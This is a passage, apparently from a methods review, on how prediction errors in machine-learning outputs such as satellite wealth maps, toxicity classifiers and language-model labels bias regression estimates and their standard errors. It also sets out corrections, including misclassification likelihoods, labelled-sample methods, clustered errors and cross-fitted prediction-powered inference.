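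Electrification raises a similar concern. When the grid reaches a village, its lights come on before anyone has become richer, and a model that associates bright villages with wealth will predict a gain. In *Using Satellite Imagery and Machine Learning to Estimate the Livelihood Impact*, Ratledge, Cadamuro and colleagues (2021) took two precautions when studying grid expansion in Uganda. They trained their model only on daytime images, at a resolution of 30 metres, which is too coarse to show power lines reliably. They also left electricity out of the survey-based wealth index, so that a connection would not count as wealth in itself. They did not measure how much bias night lights would have caused. The Africa-wide map released with *Beyond Point Predictions* (Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues, 2026) uses night-light images as well as daytime ones, so it is a risky outcome for a study of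 electrification.

### Urban and rural errors in wealth maps

Many policies reach urban and rural places unequally, so prediction errors that differ between the two can bias estimates of the policies' effects. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, trained a separate wealth model for each of ten countries and tested it on places held out of training. They measured rank correlation, which is 1 when predictions put places in the right order. It was 0.71 to 0.83 within whole countries, but 0.51 to 0.74 among urban places and 0.40 to 0.82 among rural ones. Much of the national accuracy seems to come from distinguishing urban from rural places. In Honduras, predictions of only whether a place was urban had a rank correlation with wealth of 0.75, compared with 0.82 for the model trained on wealth.

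Predicted wealth was on average too low in urban areas and too high in rural ones. Shrinkage alone would cause this, because urban areas are richer. To test whether anything else contributed, Aiken and colleagues simulated an aid programme for the poorest fifth of places, comparing the satellite predictions with surveyed wealth plus random noise of the same mean squared error. Such noise makes rural places look less poor relative to urban ones, so rural places get too little aid.

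In eight countries, using the satellite predictions to target aid also selected too few rural places. In Peru, 97% of the places that should have received aid were rural, but only 92% of those selected were. In the Philippines and the United States, too many rural places were selected. In the Philippines, 90% of the places selected should have been rural, but 94% were. Aiken and colleagues attribute this to models that associate built-up land with wealth and so miss poor urban neighbourhoods. Shrinkage cannot explain the error in these two countries, so the urban setting appears to affect it separately from wealth.

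*Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026) also found a large gap. It tested predictions from phone and satellite data for small administrative areas and reports a rank correlation of 0.76 in rural areas but only 0.52 in urban ones. All 1,925 areas below the poverty threshold used in training were rural, which may contribute to the gap, but the comparison does not identify its cause.

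Controlling for urban status removes any difference in average error between urban and rural places, but not a difference in shrinkage, which can be serious when effects also differ between them. Rambachan and colleagues point out that unequal shrinkage can reverse the sign of an average effect even if the error is non-differential within each group. Suppose a project raises wealth by 10 points in rural villages and lowers it by 6 in urban neighbourhoods, with equal numbers of each. The true average effect is +2. If the shrinkage factor is 0.3 in rural places and 0.8 in urban ones, the effects estimated from the map are +3 and −4.8, which average −0.9.

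### Whether training removes such errors

The optimistic view that training should remove errors related to X goes back to Fong and Tyler (2021), who argued it for predicted regressors in *Machine Learning Predictions as Regression Covariates*. In one of their examples, a researcher predicts from surname and county whether a voter identifies as white, and uses the prediction to explain vote choice. Their method requires that the prediction be unrelated to the residual ε, the part of vote choice that the true regressors leave unexplained. By the definition of a regression, ε is uncorrelated with the true regressor, so a model that tracked ε would predict the regressor less well than it could.

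Fong and Tyler describe this as "not a theorem" and conclude only that accurate predictions satisfy the requirement to some extent. They also advise excluding inputs closely related to ε. In an application about voting, they excluded party identification from the model's inputs, much as Ratledge and colleagues excluded night lights.

The main step of the argument fails for predicted outcomes. Wealth is correlated with roofs, roads and lights, so a model predicts wealth better by using them, even if they are what a project will change. A weaker version of the argument still applies if X can be determined from the inputs, since a model that minimizes mean squared error then has no error related to X in its training data. But removing a bias of b lowers the mean squared error by only b² · Var(X). For a bias of 3 points, that is 2.25 if half the training villages have the project, and 0.4 if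 5% do. Starting from a mean squared error of about 100, a model trained on limited data could easily fail to achieve so small an improvement.

A model's errors balance out only over its training examples, and elsewhere they may depend on the regressor. Gordon and colleagues checked a widely used global map of forest loss against 2,000 hand-labelled points in Africa. False alarms were concentrated in the dense forests of central Africa, while missed losses were more common in dry areas with fewer trees. They suggest that the map detects the clearing of large, intact forests better than scattered losses. A policy that operates mainly in drylands would then appear to cause less deforestation than it does.

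Shrinkage can also differ between regions, because images can carry less information about wealth in some regions than in others. *Beyond Point Predictions* reports 90% prediction intervals, ranges that should contain the true wealth of nine places in ten. The median interval is 28.7 points wide on the 100-point scale, even though the map has an R² of 0.75. Intervals are wide in most of North Africa, but not in Egypt.

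The hardest case is a treatment that is absent from the training data. Rambachan and colleagues show that the researcher then has to assume that the treatment does not change the images directly. In the Indian crop-burning trial, for instance, the payment contract must affect the infrared readings only by changing whether farmers burn their fields. As a partial check, they propose estimating the effect from different summaries of the same images and converting each estimate into units of the outcome. The estimates should agree if the assumption and their other conditions hold. The Kenyan roofs and building areas fail this kind of check, since the wealth gain estimated from one is more than twice that from the other. Agreement would be weaker evidence than disagreement, because two summaries can share the same error.

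### Testing for the bias with labelled units

To test for the bias, Gordon and colleagues recommend the regression mentioned earlier, of ν on X among labelled units:

ν = a + bX + u

The coefficient b estimates the whole bias, whatever its source. This regression needs the same controls and fixed effects as the main one. The labelled units must represent the study population and include different values of X. They must also be kept out of model training, because a model's errors are usually smaller on its training data. Errors in neighbouring places tend to be similar, so the standard error may need to allow for that.

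A non-significant result does not show that the bias is small. With 200 labelled villages, half of them with the project, and errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, b has a standard error of 1.4. An estimate of 1 would have a 95% interval from −1.8 to 3.8, which includes a bias three-quarters the size of a 5-point effect. Gordon and colleagues had this problem when they re-examined a study of gold mining and deforestation in Africa. The naive coefficient was 0.0018. The estimated bias was 0.0013, with a standard error of 0.0050, so the bias could have been zero or several times the coefficient. Ruling out a small bias can take thousands of labels. The estimate of b can also be subtracted from the naive slope to correct it, which is the basic step of prediction-powered inference.

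Adding Y to the test regression separates α from γ and so indicates whether the error depends on X beyond its relation to the outcome. But this longer regression is sensitive to noise in the survey. If surveyors record Y + s, where s is random noise unrelated to X, the computed error is ν − s. In the original test regression, the noise makes b less precise but doesn't bias it. In the longer regression, s enters the error and the measured outcome with opposite signs. If wealth has a variance of 400 within each group and the noise has a variance of 40, a true γ of −0.25 is estimated as −0.32. For a project that raises wealth by 5 points, the estimated α is then about 0.3 even if the true value is zero.

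## Yes-or-no outcomes: misclassification and its correction

Many outcomes have only two values, such as whether a village is poor, whether a plot of forest was cleared, or whether a comment is toxic. If Y is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the coefficient β in a linear regression of Y on a yes-or-no regressor is the difference in the share of yes outcomes between the two groups. If 30% of villages with a project and 40% of villages without one are poor, β is −10 percentage points.

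A classifier is a model that assigns each unit to a category. Its false-positive rate a₀ is the share of true noes that it labels yes, and its false-negative rate a₁ is the share of true yeses that it labels no. The share of yes labels that are wrong is a different quantity, which depends on both rates and on how common the outcome is.

### Why the error always runs against the truth

A false negative has a prediction error ν of −1 and a false positive an error of 1. The average error is therefore −a₁ among true yeses and a₀ among true noes, and the slope of the error on the truth is

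E[ν | Y = 1] − E[ν | Y = 0] = −(a₀ + a₁)

This is negative for any classifier that makes mistakes, even if the mistakes are random. The shrinkage occurs here because the outcome has only two values, which rules out classical error, whereas for continuous outcomes it came from how models are fitted.

Now let p(X) be the true share of yeses at each value of the regressor, and assume non-differential error, so that a₀ and a₁ are the same at every X. The share of units labelled yes is

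E[Ŷ | X] = a₀ · (1 − p(X)) + (1 − a₁) · p(X) = a₀ + (1 − a₀ − a₁) · p(X)

The constant a₀ drops out of any comparison between groups, which leaves

naive slope = (1 − a₀ − a₁) · β

If the false-positive and false-negative rates are both 10%, true shares of 30% and 40% become 34% and 42%, so a true effect of 10 percentage points appears as 8. The estimated effect keeps the correct sign as long as the two error rates sum to less than 1.

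A classifier's accuracy can be a poor guide to this factor. If 5% of plots were cleared, a classifier that misses half of the cleared plots and wrongly flags 1% of the others is 96.6% accurate. But its factor is 1 − 0.01 − 0.50 = 0.49, so the regression estimates only about half the true effect.

### When the error rates differ between groups

As with continuous outcomes, differential error can produce an estimated effect when the true effect is zero. Suppose 30% of each group is poor, and the classifier identifies 90% of the poor in the treated group but only 80% in the control group. Without false positives, it labels 27% of the treated and 24% of the controls as poor, so the estimated effect is 3 percentage points. Equal false-positive rates would not change this estimate, because they would add the same amount to both shares.

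When the true share p is the same in both groups, the spurious effect is

(gap in a₀) · (1 − p) − (gap in a₁) · p

where each gap is the treated group's rate minus the controls'. For rare outcomes, false positives matter far more. If 5% of plots were cleared, a 1-point gap in false-positive rates moves the estimate by 0.95 points, while a 10-point gap in false-negative rates moves it by only 0.5.

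TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, show such an error in Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier made by the Alphabet subsidiary Jigsaw. They used it to label 448,000 comments from news sites that human annotators had rated for toxicity. Perspective agreed with the majority of annotators on 92% of comments, but it was more likely to wrongly label a comment toxic if the writer disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. They then regressed toxicity on the number of likes, identity disclosure and their interaction. Likes had a small negative coefficient when toxicity was measured with Perspective's labels, but no detectable relationship with toxicity when it was measured with the human labels. In a sample of this size, even a very small bias can be statistically significant.

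Language models have the same problem. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) warns that a researcher's choice of model can change the results, because one model may misread texts from a particular demographic or treatment group more often than another model does. Its example is a drug study in which a language model replaces a safety specialist's manual review. To see how large the difference could be, suppose 20% of patients have a side effect on either of two drugs. One model misses a quarter of the cases on the new drug and none on the old, so it finds rates of 15% on the new drug and 20% on the old. A second model misses a quarter of the cases on the old drug and none on the new. With equal numbers of patients on each drug, both models are 97.5% accurate, but the new drug's side-effect rate appears 5 percentage points lower than the old drug's with the first model and 5 points higher with the second.

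### Labels or probabilities as the outcome

Most classifiers compute a probability q for each unit and label the unit yes if q is above 0.5. A researcher can use either the label or the probability as the dependent variable. The probabilities are calibrated if they match the actual share of yeses, so that 30% of the units with a q of 0.3 are true yeses. If q also uses all the information in the inputs, it equals E[Y | Z], and the earlier results for conditional means apply. The naive slope is then β when the regressor is among the inputs, and R² · β when the regressor affects the prediction only through the outcome.

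The first of these results no longer holds when the probabilities are thresholded. In the extreme case, the inputs contain information only about whether a village has the project. If 30% of project villages and 40% of the others are poor, the predicted probabilities are 0.3 and 0.4, and their difference is correct. But both are below 0.5, so every village is labeled "not poor" and the estimated effect is zero. If the true shares were 45% and 55%, the estimated effect would be 100 percentage points instead of 10.

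In the second case, thresholding can reduce the bias. Suppose half of all villages are poor, and villages fall into two equally common types that can be told apart in the images, of which 80% and 20% are poor. The probabilities have an R² of 0.36, so a regression on them estimates a 10-point effect as 3.6 points. The labels have error rates of 20% each, so a regression on them estimates the same effect as 6 points. The labels give the larger estimate because thresholding widens the difference between the two types' predicted values from 0.6 to 1. With a rare outcome, thresholding can increase the bias instead. If nine plots in ten have a 2% probability of clearing and the rest have 32%, no plot gets a yes label, so a regression on the labels finds no effect at all, while a regression on the probabilities recovers 17% of it.

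Without a correction, using either a language model's full set of probabilities or its single most likely label as the outcome can bias the regression. Once a researcher has human labels to remove the bias, the choice between them mainly affects precision. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) compares the two in regressions corrected this way and finds that keeping the probabilities improves efficiency.

### Dividing by the factor

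The simplest correction for a linear regression is to divide the naive slope by 1 − a₀ − a₁. In the first example, 8 / 0.8 recovers the true 10 points. The division also multiplies the standard error by 1.25, and uncertainty in the error rates increases it further. If those rates are estimated from 100 poor and 100 non-poor villages, 1 − a₀ − a₁ has a standard error of about 0.04. A naive estimate of 8 points with a standard error of 1 then becomes 10 with a standard error of about 1.4.

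The method assumes that the error rates apply to the study population. This assumption often fails when researchers apply a classifier to new material. Perspective, for example, was built for social media comments, and TeBlunthuis and colleagues note that it performs much worse on news.

It also assumes that the rates are the same in every group. In the poverty example, dividing the spurious 3 points by the average factor of 0.85 gives 3.5, which is further from zero. A researcher who knows the rates in each group can instead correct each share separately:

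p = (share labelled yes − a₀) / (1 − a₀ − a₁)

This gives 27 / 0.9 = 30% for the treated and 24 / 0.8 = 30% for the controls, and the effect vanishes.

Researchers sometimes have people check only the units that a classifier flagged, which removes the false positives but none of the false negatives. In a linear regression with non-differential error rates of 10% each, this raises the factor from 0.8 to 0.9. It may not help in nonlinear models such as probit. Denteh and Nguimkeu (2025), in *Estimating Program Participation with Partial Validation*, study surveys in which only people who report having health insurance have to show a card. They prove that using the checked answers in nonlinear models without further correction does not generally reduce the bias and can reverse a coefficient's sign. In their data from Ghana, the naive estimates linked education to higher enrolment in the national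 insurance scheme, while their corrected estimates linked it to lower enrolment.

### Why logit and probit are different

Logit and probit models describe the probability of a yes as F(β₀ + β₁X), where F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. With constant error rates, the probability of a yes label is

P(Ŷ = 1 | X) = a₀ + (1 − a₀ − a₁) · F(β₀ + β₁X)

This curve rises only from a₀ to 1 − a₁. A standard logit or probit still fits a curve from 0 to 1, so its coefficients do not simply shrink by the factor 1 − a₀ − a₁. The table shows how a logit coefficient changes when both error rates are 10%. For a yes-or-no regressor, this coefficient is the difference in log odds.

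| True shares | Labelled shares | Difference in shares kept | Logit coefficient | Coefficient kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 40% | 34% and 42% | 80% | 0.44 becomes 0.34 | 77% |
| 1% and 2% | 10.8% and 11.6% | 80% | 0.70 becomes 0.08 | 11% |

In the second row, most yes labels are false positives, so doubling the true share barely changes the odds of a yes label.

With several regressors, misclassification can distort even the comparison between coefficients. In a linear regression with constant error rates, all slopes shrink in the same proportion. But Meyer and Mittag (2014), in *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models*, show that misclassification does not necessarily preserve the signs or relative sizes of probit coefficients. Denteh and Nguimkeu add that when the error rates depend on the regressors, a researcher generally cannot know the direction of the bias in advance.

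### Estimating the error rates from the labels themselves

Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton (1998), in *Misclassification of the dependent variable in a discrete-response setting*, proposed a correction that needs no true outcomes. It puts the formula for P(Ŷ = 1 | X) into the likelihood, the probability of the observed labels for given parameter values. Writing F for F(β₀ + β₁X), the log-likelihood is the sum over all units of

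Ŷ · ln[a₀ + (1 − a₀ − a₁)F] + (1 − Ŷ) · ln[1 − a₀ − (1 − a₀ − a₁)F]

A computer searches for the values of a₀, a₁ and the coefficients that maximize this sum. The error rates are visible at the ends of the curve, where the share of yes labels approaches a₀ among units that are almost certainly true noes and 1 − a₁ among those that are almost certainly true yeses.

The method therefore needs regressors that vary enough to reach both ends of the curve. With a single yes-or-no treatment, the data supply only two shares, which cannot determine two error rates and two coefficients. The method also requires a₀ + a₁ to be below 1. Without this restriction, a second solution with all the coefficients' signs reversed would fit a logit or probit equally well. The basic version also assumes that the error rates are constant and that F has the right shape. *The Effect of Misclassifications in Probit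 Models* (Hug 2010) points out that only the assumed shape of the curve separates the error rates from the coefficients.

*Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis* (Hausman, 2001) reports that misclassifying as few as 2% of outcomes caused substantial bias in the original simulations. When Hausman and his co-authors applied the method to job changes in a large US survey, they estimated that 6% of people who stayed in their jobs were recorded as changing and that 31% of job changes were missed. A method that assumes no shape for F gave 4% and 40%. The implied factors, one minus the sum of the two error rates, are 0.63 and 0.56, so the assumed shape moderately affects the correction.

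The original simulations used samples of 5,000. Hug repeated them with 1,000 to 5,000 observations and error rates of up to 20%. When the two error rates were equal and the method estimated a single common rate, it generally began to outperform ordinary probit at error rates of about 5%, although this depended on the sample size and the coefficient. But when the method estimated the two equal rates separately, ordinary probit had the smaller typical error at every sample size. The search for the best parameter values also often failed to converge, and Hug left those cases out of the results.

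If the error rates depend on the regressors, the basic method can increase the bias. Meyer and Mittag compared survey answers about food stamps with administrative records. Corrections that assumed errors were unrelated to the regressors made the bias worse in every case they examined where that assumption was false. Corrections that used the records, or an accurate model of who misreports, performed well. *Statistical inference for association studies in the presence of binary outcome misclassification* (2023) presents a method that lets both error rates vary with the regressors and needs no true outcomes. The R package described in *COMBO and COMMA* (2025) implements it. However, without true outcomes, researchers can do little to check whether they have modelled the errors correctly.

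### Adding a labelled sample

TeBlunthuis and colleagues extend the likelihood approach to studies that have true outcomes for some units. It combines the regression of interest with an error model, which gives the probability of each label for a given truth and given regressors. The two kinds of unit contribute different terms to the likelihood:

labelled unit: P(Y | X) · P(Ŷ | Y, X)

unlabelled unit: P(Y = 1 | X) · P(Ŷ | Y = 1, X) + P(Y = 0 | X) · P(Ŷ | Y = 0, X)

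The method uses the labelled units to estimate how the errors vary with the regressors, so it can correct differential error. For each unlabelled unit, the likelihood sums over both possible true outcomes, weighting each by its probability.

They tested the method on simulated data with a yes-or-no outcome and two regressors, whose true logit coefficients were 0.7 and −0.7. The data sets had 1,000 to 10,000 observations, of which 100 to 400 had human labels. In one simulation the classifier was 72% accurate and its errors were unrelated to the regressors. In the other it was 73% accurate and its errors had a correlation of 0.1 with one regressor.

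The naive regression was biased in both simulations, severely in the second. If a 72% accurate classifier makes both mistakes equally often, misclassification multiplies the coefficient by 0.44, so a coefficient of 0.7 should come out near 0.3. Multiple imputation, which fills in the missing outcomes several times and averages the results, remained biased even with more human labels. TeBlunthuis and colleagues also tested the method from Zhang's *How Using Machine Learning Classification as a Variable in Regression*, which puts the classifier's measured error rates into the likelihood. It came closer to the truth in the first simulation but could not handle errors related to a regressor. Only the correction with a full error model gave estimates that approached the true values in both simulations, but its confidence intervals were inaccurate when there were few human labels.

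A regression on the human labels alone was also unbiased, and in the second simulation the correction was much more precise than that regression only when the data set was large. This is because a label from a 72% accurate classifier carries roughly 0.44², or 19%, of the information in a human label when the outcome is balanced and the error rates are known. A thousand such labels therefore carry as much information as at most about 190 human labels, and having to estimate the error rates reduces that number further.

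The correction also depends on specifying the error model correctly. When TeBlunthuis and colleagues repeated the second simulation with a misspecified error model, the estimates were biased again. They suggest considering every input the classifier uses when building the error model, which is hardly practical for a language model that reads the whole text. Design-based supervised learning needs no error model because it draws the labelled units with known probabilities.

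A review of 48 studies from 2013 to 2021 that classified text by machine learning found only one that corrected for misclassification. The labels were a dependent variable in 40% of the studies. While 85% reported a measure of the classifier's performance, only 19% mentioned that misclassification might affect their results.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues treat human labels as the truth, but human annotators also make mistakes. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) warns that ignoring annotation errors can bias a regression even when accuracy is above 90%. It proposes a correction that combines several imperfect labels for each unit, from different people or models, without treating any as correct. The paper also extends this correction to misclassified outcomes.

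## Why the reported standard errors are wrong

A regression table gives a standard error next to each coefficient, and when the outcome is a prediction, both numbers can be wrong. For a regression of Ŷ on X, statistical software computes the standard error as approximately

√[ Var(e) / (N · Var(X)) ]

where e is the part of Ŷ that X does not explain. This estimates how much the slope would vary if the researcher drew N other independent units and applied the same model to them. True outcomes do not appear in the formula, so it cannot reflect how far the predictions are from them.

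The practical test of a standard error is coverage, the share of repeated samples in which the confidence interval contains β. Escanciano and Puerta-Cuartas (2026), in *Locally Robust Inference with Outcomes Predicted by Machine Learning*, give an approximate formula for the coverage of a 95% interval:

coverage ≈ Φ(1.96λ − b) − Φ(−1.96λ − b)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, b is the estimator's bias divided by its actual standard deviation across repeated samples, and λ is the average reported standard error divided by that standard deviation. If b is 0 and λ is 1, coverage is 95%. In a naive regression, prediction error moves b away from 0, and λ can fall below 1 because the usual formula ignores the uncertainty in the trained model and the correlation between nearby places. Researchers who try to remove the bias with labelled units can add a fourth problem if they also trained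 the model on those units.

### A narrow interval around the wrong slope

In the pure shrinkage case described earlier, the slope and the variance of the outcome are both multiplied by R². If X explains only a small part of the outcome, the residual variance shrinks in almost the same proportion, and the standard error shrinks by the square root of R². For 1,000 villages, half of them with a project that raises wealth by 5 points, an R² of 0.75 gives:

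| | Surveyed wealth | Predicted wealth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 5 | 3.75 | 0.75 |
| Standard error | 1.26 | 1.10 | 0.87 |
| t-statistic (slope / standard error) | 3.95 | 3.42 | 0.87 |

Using the map instead of a survey of the same villages makes real effects harder to detect, because the slope shrinks proportionally more than the standard error and the t-statistic falls. The smaller standard error makes the map look more precise than the survey, but the researcher would need a third more villages to make up for the lower t-statistic.

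Under these conditions, a test of whether β is zero remains valid, because the naive slope is zero whenever β is. The confidence interval does not, because it centres on 3.75 instead of 5. The coverage formula shows what happens as the researcher adds villages:

| Villages | Naive standard error | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.46 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 1.10 | 79% |
| 10,000 | 0.35 | 5% |
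| 100,000 | 0.11 | 0% |

Motwani and Witten (2023), in *Revisiting inference after prediction*, prove that if an estimator does not converge to β but its standard error goes to zero, its distance from β, measured in standard errors, has no limiting distribution. The usual critical value of 1.96 therefore has no justification. Gronsbell, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Another look at statistical inference with machine learning-imputed data*, describe naive inferences as "biased, though often very precise". Gordon and colleagues encountered this problem in the gold-mining study, where correcting for prediction error widened the confidence intervals.

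### The trained model is also an estimate

An extreme example shows how a standard error can leave out the uncertainty from training the model. Suppose a researcher surveys 100 villages, half of them with the project, and trains a model whose only input is whether a village has the project. The model predicts the average surveyed wealth of each group. When the researcher applies it to 100,000 villages, all villages in a group get the same prediction, so the regression fits perfectly and the reported standard error is zero. But the slope is the difference between the two groups' average wealth in the survey, and its actual standard error is 4 points.

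In general, the variance of the slope has two parts:

Var(slope) = variance from the choice of places, given the model + variance from the choice of training data

The usual standard error includes only the first part, which falls as the researcher predicts outcomes for more places. It omits the second part, which depends on the number of training labels and stays the same however many places the map covers.

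Suppose a team trains a linear model on 500 villages to predict wealth from X and image features. Wealth has a variance of 400 within each group, of which the images explain 300. When the team uses predictions for 10,000 villages, the reported standard error of the slope is 0.35. This omits training uncertainty, which contributes 0.89, so the actual standard error is 0.96. The estimated slope is right on average because X is among the inputs, but the 95% interval covers the true slope only 52% of the time.

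If the researcher knew E[Y | Z] exactly, there would be no training uncertainty and 0.35 would be the correct standard error. It is smaller than the 0.40 from surveying all 10,000 villages because the conditional mean leaves out random variation in wealth that is unrelated to the project. An interval narrower than the full survey's can therefore be valid, but it is misleading when the researcher treats a model fitted to a limited sample as if it were the conditional mean.

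Motwani and Witten tested both cases. They simulated an outcome that depended on four inputs, one of which was the regressor, and trained flexible additive models on 300 observations. They then applied each model to new samples of increasing size, 1,000 times per setting. Coverage of the naive intervals was below 95% and fell further as the samples grew. Naive tests also rejected the null too often when the true effect was zero, which pure shrinkage would not cause. When they replaced the trained models with the true conditional mean, the naive intervals and tests worked correctly.

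Escanciano and Puerta-Cuartas report exact coverage rates for a similar design. The regressor was yes or no, with a true coefficient of 1, and the data also contained five control variables and ten other inputs. They trained gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, on all of these variables and used the predictions as the outcome. Each row summarizes 1,000 simulated data sets:

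| Observations | Average bias of naive estimate | Naive coverage | Coverage after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −0.277 | 7.8% | 95.1% |
| 1,000 | −0.209 | 3.5% | 94.3% |
| 2,000 | −0.147 | 2.8% | 93.4% |
| 5,000 | −0.100 | 0.3% | 95.2% |

A perfect model would have given no bias here, because the regressor was among the inputs. The bias comes from regularization, which keeps a model from fitting noise but also shrinks the difference it predicts between the two groups. With more data, the bias shrank more slowly than the sampling error, so coverage fell. The correction adds back the part of the observed outcome that the model missed, which in this design amounts to using the observed outcome itself.

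Bias explains only part of the low coverage in these results, because the intervals were also too narrow. At 500 observations, the bias and total error imply that the naive estimate had a standard deviation of about 0.125. With a bias of −0.277, intervals of the correct width would still have had coverage of only about 40%. Actual coverage was 7.8%, which implies that the reported standard errors were less than half the correct size.

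A bootstrap that retrains the model can account for the missing uncertainty:

1. Draw training units at random with replacement and retrain the model on them.
2. Draw places from the study sample in the same way and predict their outcomes with the retrained model.
3. Regress these predictions on X and record the slope.
4. Repeat many times and use the standard deviation of the slopes as the standard error.

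Each repetition requires a complete training run and a new set of predictions. This may be easy for a small regression model but takes a lot of computation for a deep network that covers a continent. The researcher also needs the training surveys and the images, and many downstream users have only the finished map. Retraining doesn't remove shrinkage either, since every retrained model shrinks its predictions too. In the simulation above, retraining could at best have raised coverage from 7.8% to about 40%.

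For someone using a published map, the training error is a fixed bias, and it is the same in every study that uses the map. The two African aid studies share one map, so agreement between their results is weaker evidence than agreement between studies with separately measured outcomes. A researcher who has labelled units that were not used in training does not need to retrain the model. Gronsbell and colleagues explain that methods using such labels treat the model as fixed and ignore the uncertainty from training it. This is legitimate because the labels measure the errors of that particular model.

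### Errors that nearby places share

The usual formula also assumes independent units, but neighbouring villages often have similar prediction errors. The villages may appear in the same hazy image or share a building style that the model misreads. In the African wealth map, two villages in the same 6.7-kilometre cell have the same predicted value, so the second adds no information about wealth.

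*From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026), a set of guidelines for making maps from satellite data, warns that positively correlated errors do not cancel out in an average, so the uncertainty can be much larger than a calculation based on 1/√n suggests. It cites Wadoux and Heuvelink, who found that several high-profile studies had understated their uncertainty for this reason. To calculate the uncertainty of an average correctly, map users need to know how the errors of different pixels are related, as well as the error margin for each pixel.

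For a regression slope, the damage depends on whether the regressor is also similar among neighbours. With clusters of m villages each, the usual standard error should be multiplied by about

√[ 1 + (m − 1) · ρ_X · ρ_e ]

where ρ_X and ρ_e are the correlations, within clusters, of the regressor and of the regression residuals. Suppose the 1,000 villages lie in 50 districts of 20, the project covers whole districts (so ρ_X is 1), and ρ_e is 0.1. The standard error is then 1.7 times as large, and the naive interval widens from 1.6–5.9 to 0.1–7.4. If a lottery had assigned the project village by village, ρ_X would be near zero and the usual standard error would be about right.

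Clustered standard errors allow for such correlation. Writing x for X minus its mean, they estimate the variance of the slope as

Σ_clusters ( Σ_villages x · e )² / ( Σ x² )²

where the inner sum covers the villages in one cluster. Squaring that sum brings in the products of different villages' residuals, which the usual formula leaves out. Spatial HAC standard errors (for "heteroskedasticity and autocorrelation consistent") do without fixed clusters and give such products less weight as the distance between two places grows.

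A block bootstrap resamples whole areas instead of single places. *Using spatial modeling to address covariate measurement error* (2025) describes one version, in which the researcher picks a sampled location at random, draws a rectangle around it and keeps every observation inside. The researcher adds more rectangles in the same way until the new sample is as large as the original, then computes the estimate and repeats the whole procedure. For regressions that use labelled units to correct the bias, *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (2025) gives a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters and repeats both the regression and the correction each time.

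Blocks must be large enough to contain most of the correlation, but there must be enough of them to show how much the estimate varies. *A unified framework for estimating direct causal effect under spatial confounding* (2026) uses square blocks whose sides are proportional to the width of the study area divided by the fourth root of the number of places. With 10,000 places, that could mean blocks a tenth as wide as the area. The paper recommends HAC or block-bootstrap intervals over the usual ones, but found that even these had too little coverage when spatial confounding was weak. It attributes the remaining error to quantities that are estimated in an earlier step and not re-estimated when the final data are resampled. A block bootstrap that keeps the wealth map fixed likewise misses the uncertainty from training, because that uncertainty affects every block at once.

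Better standard errors also don't correct bias in the estimate, because they measure only sampling variance, so the confidence interval can still be centred on the wrong value. *Conditional validity of prediction-powered inference for spatially dependent finite populations* (Shirota, 2026) shows that part of the bias can remain even after a correction with labelled places, if some kinds of place were more likely to be labelled and the correction does not fully allow for it. If the researcher draws the labelled places at random with known probabilities and weights them accordingly, the correction is unbiased however the errors are arranged in space.

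### Using the same labels to train and to correct

A researcher who uses labelled units to correct the naive slope has to keep those units out of training. If the model trains on them and memorizes every label, its measured errors are all zero. The researcher then subtracts nothing from the naive slope and concludes that the correction has no uncertainty, so the "corrected" interval is the same as the naive one.

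Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, measured the effect of this "double-dipping" on data for 46,418 locations. They regressed housing prices on income, night-time lights and road length, using 1,000 labelled locations for the correction. They trained the prediction model either on separate labels alone or on those plus the 1,000 used for the correction. The table shows results for the income coefficient over 200 simulation runs. The 90% intervals should contain the true coefficient in about 90% of runs. Widths are relative to an interval computed from the 1,000 labelled locations without predictions.

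| Separate training labels | Coverage, labels reused | Width, labels reused | Coverage, labels held out | Width, labels held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 | 92% | 0.75 | 93% | 0.92 |
| 4,600 | 83% | 0.53 | 92% | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 51% | 0.32 | 94% | 1.01 |

Reusing the 1,000 labels did little harm when they were only 4% of the training data. When they were half of it, the predictions seemed to narrow the interval by two-thirds, but with held-out labels the predictions did not narrow it.

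The simplest remedy is sample splitting, in which some labels train the model and the rest measure its errors. This is valid but leaves fewer labels for each task. Cross-fitting uses every label for both tasks. The researcher divides the labelled units into K groups, called folds, and trains K models, each on all folds but one. Each model predicts the outcomes in the fold it was not trained on. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains that this works because no unit's label influenced the model that predicts its outcome, so the errors in a fold behave like errors on new data.

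Cross-fitting does not correct a naive regression by itself. Escanciano and Puerta-Cuartas used five folds in the simulation described above, and naive coverage still fell to 0.3%. The held-out errors have to enter the estimate. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, do this with a method called cross-prediction. It averages the K models' predictions for each unlabelled unit and subtracts the bias measured on the held-out folds. With one regressor, and with x again measured from its mean, the slope is

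[ (1/N) Σ_unlabelled x · Ŷ_average − (1/n) Σ_labelled x · ν_held-out ] / [ (1/N) Σ_unlabelled x² ]

The K models share most of their training data, so the terms in this formula are not independent. Zrnic and Candès prove that the usual normal approximation still holds in large samples if training is stable, meaning that models trained on different samples give increasingly similar predictions as n grows. To estimate the variance, they train further models on random subsets of the labelled units and measure each model's errors on the units left out. Their simulations used 10 folds and 30 such models, or 40 training runs per data set. *Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions* (2026) gives conditions under which inference remains valid without cross-fitting, such as a sufficiently simple class of models or a sufficiently stable training method. These conditions are hard to check for a deep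 network.

Zrnic and Candès compared the alternatives on 3,192 field-checked locations in the Amazon to estimate the share of forest lost between 2000 and 2015. They treated between 319 and 957 locations as labelled and hid the other labels. Leaving out the bias correction badly reduced coverage. Keeping the correction but training one model on all the labels reduced coverage less, and this loss disappeared as the number of labels grew. Cross-prediction kept the correct coverage, with narrower intervals than sample splitting. In Californian survey data on income, age and sex, sample splitting gave wider intervals than ignoring the predictions, while cross-prediction gave narrower ones.

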